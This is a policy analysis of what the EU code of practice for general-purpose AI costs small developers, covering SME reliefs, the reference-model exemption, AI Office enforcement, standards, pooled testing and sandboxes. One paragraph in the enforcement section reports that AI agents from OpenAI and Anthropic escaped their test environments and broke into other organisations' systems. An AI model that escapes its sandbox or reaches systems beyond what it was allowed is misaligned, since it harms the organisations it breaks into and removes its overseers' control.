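| One board member in place of a committee | €36,000 a year | Fairly certain |
| No separate risk executive or internal audit team | €250,000 a year | Depends on how the AI Office reads the text |
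| Help with outside evaluations | Up to €432,000 per model | The AI Office may decline |

The possible reporting exemption appears only in the introductory recitals of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues. No measure in the chapter exempts a small firm from any particular report, so for now the recital helps small firms little. A small developer must still report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

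A developer uses the Model Report to explain to the AI Office why its model is safe enough to release. The report includes the test results, a description of the safeguards and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. A smaller firm may reduce the detail "to the extent necessary" to reflect its limited capacity. If that cut the work from 500 hours to 350, the firm would save €15,000 at €100 an hour, but it would still have to run the tests that the report describes.

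The board clause is easier to use. A large signatory can satisfy the code's rule on responsibilities by giving oversight to a board committee or independent body, while a smaller firm may give it mainly to one board member. If three committee members each work two days on each of six meetings a year, oversight takes 36 days. One person would take 12 days, which saves €36,000 a year at €1,500 a day.

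A less noticeable part of the same clause could save more money. Large signatories need an executive who monitors risk and isn't also in charge of research or products. Smaller firms need at least one executive to monitor risk, but the text doesn't repeat the ban on doing both jobs. Their boards can also review the safety process periodically instead of having an internal audit team do it. The developer might therefore avoid hiring a €150,000 risk executive and a €100,000 auditor. The check is less independent, though, because the person who wants to release the model may also be the one who decides whether its risks are under control.

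The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the rule and adds a detailed checklist. The checklist could save a small firm some legal fees, but it appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the code.

Help with outside evaluations could be the most valuable, because evaluators' fees were the largest cost in the testing programme. Under the code, small firms may contact the AI Office, "which may provide support or resources", but a firm can't budget on support that isn't guaranteed. The same offer covers monitoring after release, when a developer must give outside evaluators free access to its model.

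If the AI Office gave no help, the other reliefs in the table would save the developer about €300,000 in a year with one new model. That is 0.5% of its revenue, or roughly a quarter of its testing costs, so the clauses are useful but do not change who can afford to train such a model.

Another exemption, based on a model's capabilities, could help small developers more. A model is exempt from the chapter's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exempt measures include encrypted storage, background checks, regular attack exercises and a team that responds to security alerts. Employing five security specialists at €100,000 each would cost €500,000 a year. A developer well behind the leaders would often qualify, although the text includes no method for comparing two models that are better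 at different things.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Appendix 2 of the safety chapter lets a developer skip some work if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or its developer must have completed a full risk assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. The company making the comparison must also know enough about how the reference model works, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

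The new model must then meet three conditions of its own. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference in design or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous. If the developer is unsure about the reference model, it must leave a wider safety margin.

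A developer whose model qualifies can skip outside evaluations and doesn't have to give evaluators free access after release, but it still runs its own tests. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months. In the earlier programme, skipping outside evaluations saves €108,000 for each of the four risks, or €432,000 in total.

A lab updating its own model uses the previous model as the reference, and under the code, the lab is presumed to know its own models well enough. It already has the old scores and a Model Report. Testing a second model cost about €1.04 million in the earlier example, and the rule cuts this to about €610,000. The lab can't use the rule for a new flagship that is clearly better at hacking. The rule works best for minor updates and for smaller, cheaper versions of a model that has already passed.

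A start-up building on an open model can download the model's parameters, which removes one obstacle. But the code treats the start-up as having sufficient knowledge of the model only if it has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, and the parameters alone may not reveal what data the model learned from. The open model also has to meet the conditions for a reference model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B meets the first condition because it has been on the market since July 2024, even though Meta never signed the code. A newer open model fails that condition if its developer has sent no Model Report.

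Even then, few start-ups would need the rule. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company modifying it would have to spend about €20 million on chips to pass the one-third threshold for becoming a model provider. Start-ups that spend less have no testing duties anyway, and those that spend more usually want a more capable model, which might score too high to qualify. The rule mainly helps start-ups that pass the threshold without raising the model's score much, for example by training it heavily in Finnish while leaving its hacking ability unchanged.

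A start-up that has trained its own model just above the threshold can pay to run the benchmarks over the internet on a leading lab's model, which serves as the reference model. It may find that its own model scores lower on every benchmark, but it still can't inspect the reference model's parameters, training methods or full safety file. It could argue that the lab's published reports give it enough information, but the code contains no such presumption, and the AI Office could disagree.

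The start-up could choose an old open model as its reference, but training methods improve, so a model trained in 2026 may outperform a 2024 model that took several times as much computing. The newer model would then fail the benchmark condition.

| | Lab updating its own model | Start-up building on an open model | Start-up without inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the reference model well enough | Assumed | Possibly | Doubtful |
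| Scores no higher | Often, for minor updates | Usually only after narrow training | Likely against a leading model |
| Outside evaluations skipped | All four risks | Some risks, if it has testing duties at all | Probably none |
| Testing cost | €610,000 | Zero for most start-ups | €1.25 million |

The newcomer therefore pays about twice as much as the lab to test a model that may be much less dangerous. The gap is partly justified, since regulators have more reason to trust a comparison between two models when somebody has examined both. The AI Office receives signatories' Model Reports, so it could make such comparisons for small developers without revealing the labs' secrets, but the chapter doesn't provide for that.

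A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone finds it has a dangerous ability. A developer relying on it then has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. A lab can probably use another of its own models, while a start-up that relied on a single open model may face an unplanned bill of €432,000.

### What signing has brought since August 2026

The European Commission promised to check mainly whether signatories kept to the code. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

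The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal questions three weeks later. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents model providers before the Office, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

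The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the AI Office sent some providers no request about safety because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Avoiding a request may be a benefit of cooperation, but it is easier for a company with policy staff in Brussels. Virkkunen did not say whether these providers had signed the code.

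More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. Only 22 companies are listed as signatories, so at least some of them had not signed the code. For a small developer, publishing the summary on time may have done more to avoid a formal request than signing the code.

Signing the code of practice did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic from formal requests by the AI Office. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from both companies escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission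 asked for more information in November, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The legal outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing.

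These cases are a weak test of the code's value to a small firm, because any regulator would question a company whose software had hacked other organisations, whether or not the company had signed the code. They also don't show how the AI Office would treat a small signatory that made an honest mistake in its paperwork. No one has yet published a comparison of what signatories and non-signatories spend on answering the AI Office.

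Signatories get a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss with the AI Office how to apply the code. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's meeting of 17 July. Topics included what a lab may do if competitors release unsafe models, which matters mainly to frontier developers, and how developers should tell rights holders about their data-collecting programs, which affects small developers too. Small signatories can now raise such questions directly, which many small firms could not do during the drafting.

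The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the firms that build on someone else's model. A start-up whose supplier refuses to share information can report the refusal there without paying for a lawsuit, and it doesn't need to sign anything to do so.

Large labs still have considerable influence over what compliance means. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions that partly depend on companies' own criteria, such as what counts as enough testing. She proposes a public list of the criteria companies choose, which would make labs easier to compare. An open letter reported by Uuk makes the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on how companies describe themselves. If the AI Office accepts a large lab's judgment more readily than a start-up's, the start-up will need more evidence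 to reach the same result.

### European standards and the Frontier Model Forum

Harmonised European standards, which will explain how to build and check high-risk products, could also lower developers' costs. So could the Frontier Model Forum's reports on testing and managing the risks of advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

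| | EU code of practice | European standards | Frontier Model Forum reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Model developers | Sellers of high-risk products | Frontier labs |
| Who writes the text | 13 independent experts | Committee members, many from companies and consultancies | The forum and its member companies |
| Cost of taking part | Staff time | Membership fee, staff time and travel | Membership is for frontier developers |
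| Cost of reading | Free | Standards bodies usually charge | Free |
| Legal effect | An accepted way to show compliance | Presumption of conformity | None directly |

Standards matter most to small firms because the high-risk duties fall on companies of any size. The standards have also taken the longest to produce. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the draft standard for quality management didn't go out for public comment until October 2025, after the deadline for finished standards had passed. By comparison, the experts completed the code in less than ten months.

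If the Commission is right that compliance costs 34% more without standards, the ten-person hiring-software company would pay about €217,000 for its first product instead of €162,000. The extra €55,000 is more than it would pay a half-time expert to sit on a standards committee for a year. A small firm would therefore lose more from a late standard than from having no seat on the committee, unless the finished standard suits only large companies.

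The code and the standards differ mainly in who controls the draft. Google could lobby the code's chairs but could not write the text itself, whereas a company that pays for a seat on a standards committee can submit its own wording. Independent chairs protect small firms better than open meetings do, because small firms have no time to attend. Buying the finished standards costs little, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

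The Frontier Model Forum's free reports describe how large labs assess dangerous abilities, design safeguards and work with outside evaluators. If the reports saved a small developer a quarter of the €200,000 budgeted for test design in the earlier programme, the saving would be €50,000. However, some of the labs' most useful knowledge stays among the Forum's members, who agreed in 2025 to share information with each other about threats and weaknesses in their models.

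The reports have no legal force of their own, but the code could give them some. Its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best, and "state of the art" as research and technology that go further. When the largest providers publish a method they all use, the AI Office has good evidence that it is best practice. A developer with 20 employees could therefore be expected to use a method that needs a team of 20.

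The code leaves room for cheaper methods. Its recitals say that an approach that achieves equal or better safety results more efficiently should be recognised as an advance. But a small developer has to show that its method works as well, while a forum member can cite a report it helped write.

### Pooling the cost of tests

Developers can share the tests themselves as well as advice about them. If k developers divide the cost D of building a test and each pays r to run it, the cost per developer is:

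cost = D/k + r

A set of hacking tests and a set of chemistry and biology tests would together cost about €1.72 million to build, at the prices the British government paid or expected to pay. A developer with €60 million in revenue would spend 2.9% of it to commission both sets alone. If ten such developers split the cost equally, each would pay €172,000, or 0.3% of its revenue.

They could also split the cost in proportion to revenue. Suppose one of the ten is a frontier lab with €20 billion in revenue and the other nine have €60 million each. The small developers would pay about €5,000 each and the lab €1.67 million. The lab would save about €45,000 compared with building the tests alone, though it might not want to help its competitors for such a small saving.

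The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, along with many ready-made tests. A small developer can adapt these without building its own system for launching runs and recording scores, but it still needs specialists to choose suitable tests and judge whether a low score means anything.

Public tests also become less reliable once the answers are online, because a model may learn them during training. A detailed public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. A trusted organisation therefore needs to keep the most sensitive tests private and run them for several developers. The AI Office is already paying specialists to develop tests for the code's four specified risks. Letting small signatories use them at cost would give the office's vague offer of support some practical value.

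### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up sandboxes, gives SMEs priority and normally lets them take part for free. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaches during the tests, but it remains liable for harm to others.

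Sandboxes suit a start-up with a high-risk product better than one that has trained a large model. The hiring-software company could ask the regulator whether its product is high-risk and which records it needs before spending money on the wrong ones. At the end, it would receive a report that it could use to help show compliance. The regulator doesn't write the company's technical file or run its quality system, so the company would still have to pay most of the €162,000.

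Britain's sandbox for financial technology provides some evidence that small firms can benefit. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms did. The regulator chose which firms to admit, so some of the difference could be due to their quality. Investors may also have valued the regulator's attention more than any saving on compliance.

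Capacity is the main limit on sandboxes. If each of the 27 EU countries admitted 20 firms a year, 540 could take part annually, and it would take 13 years to reach the 7,000 firms that the Commission expected to benefit from a simpler quality management system. National regulators were still comparing their early experiences with sandboxes at a meeting in November 2026, according to Uuk.

A sandbox can help more firms if the regulator publishes what it learns. The AI Act allows publication of a final report when both the company and the regulator agree. A report on one hiring program could answer the same legal question for hundreds of similar firms, but the company that did the work might not want to share the answer with its competitors.
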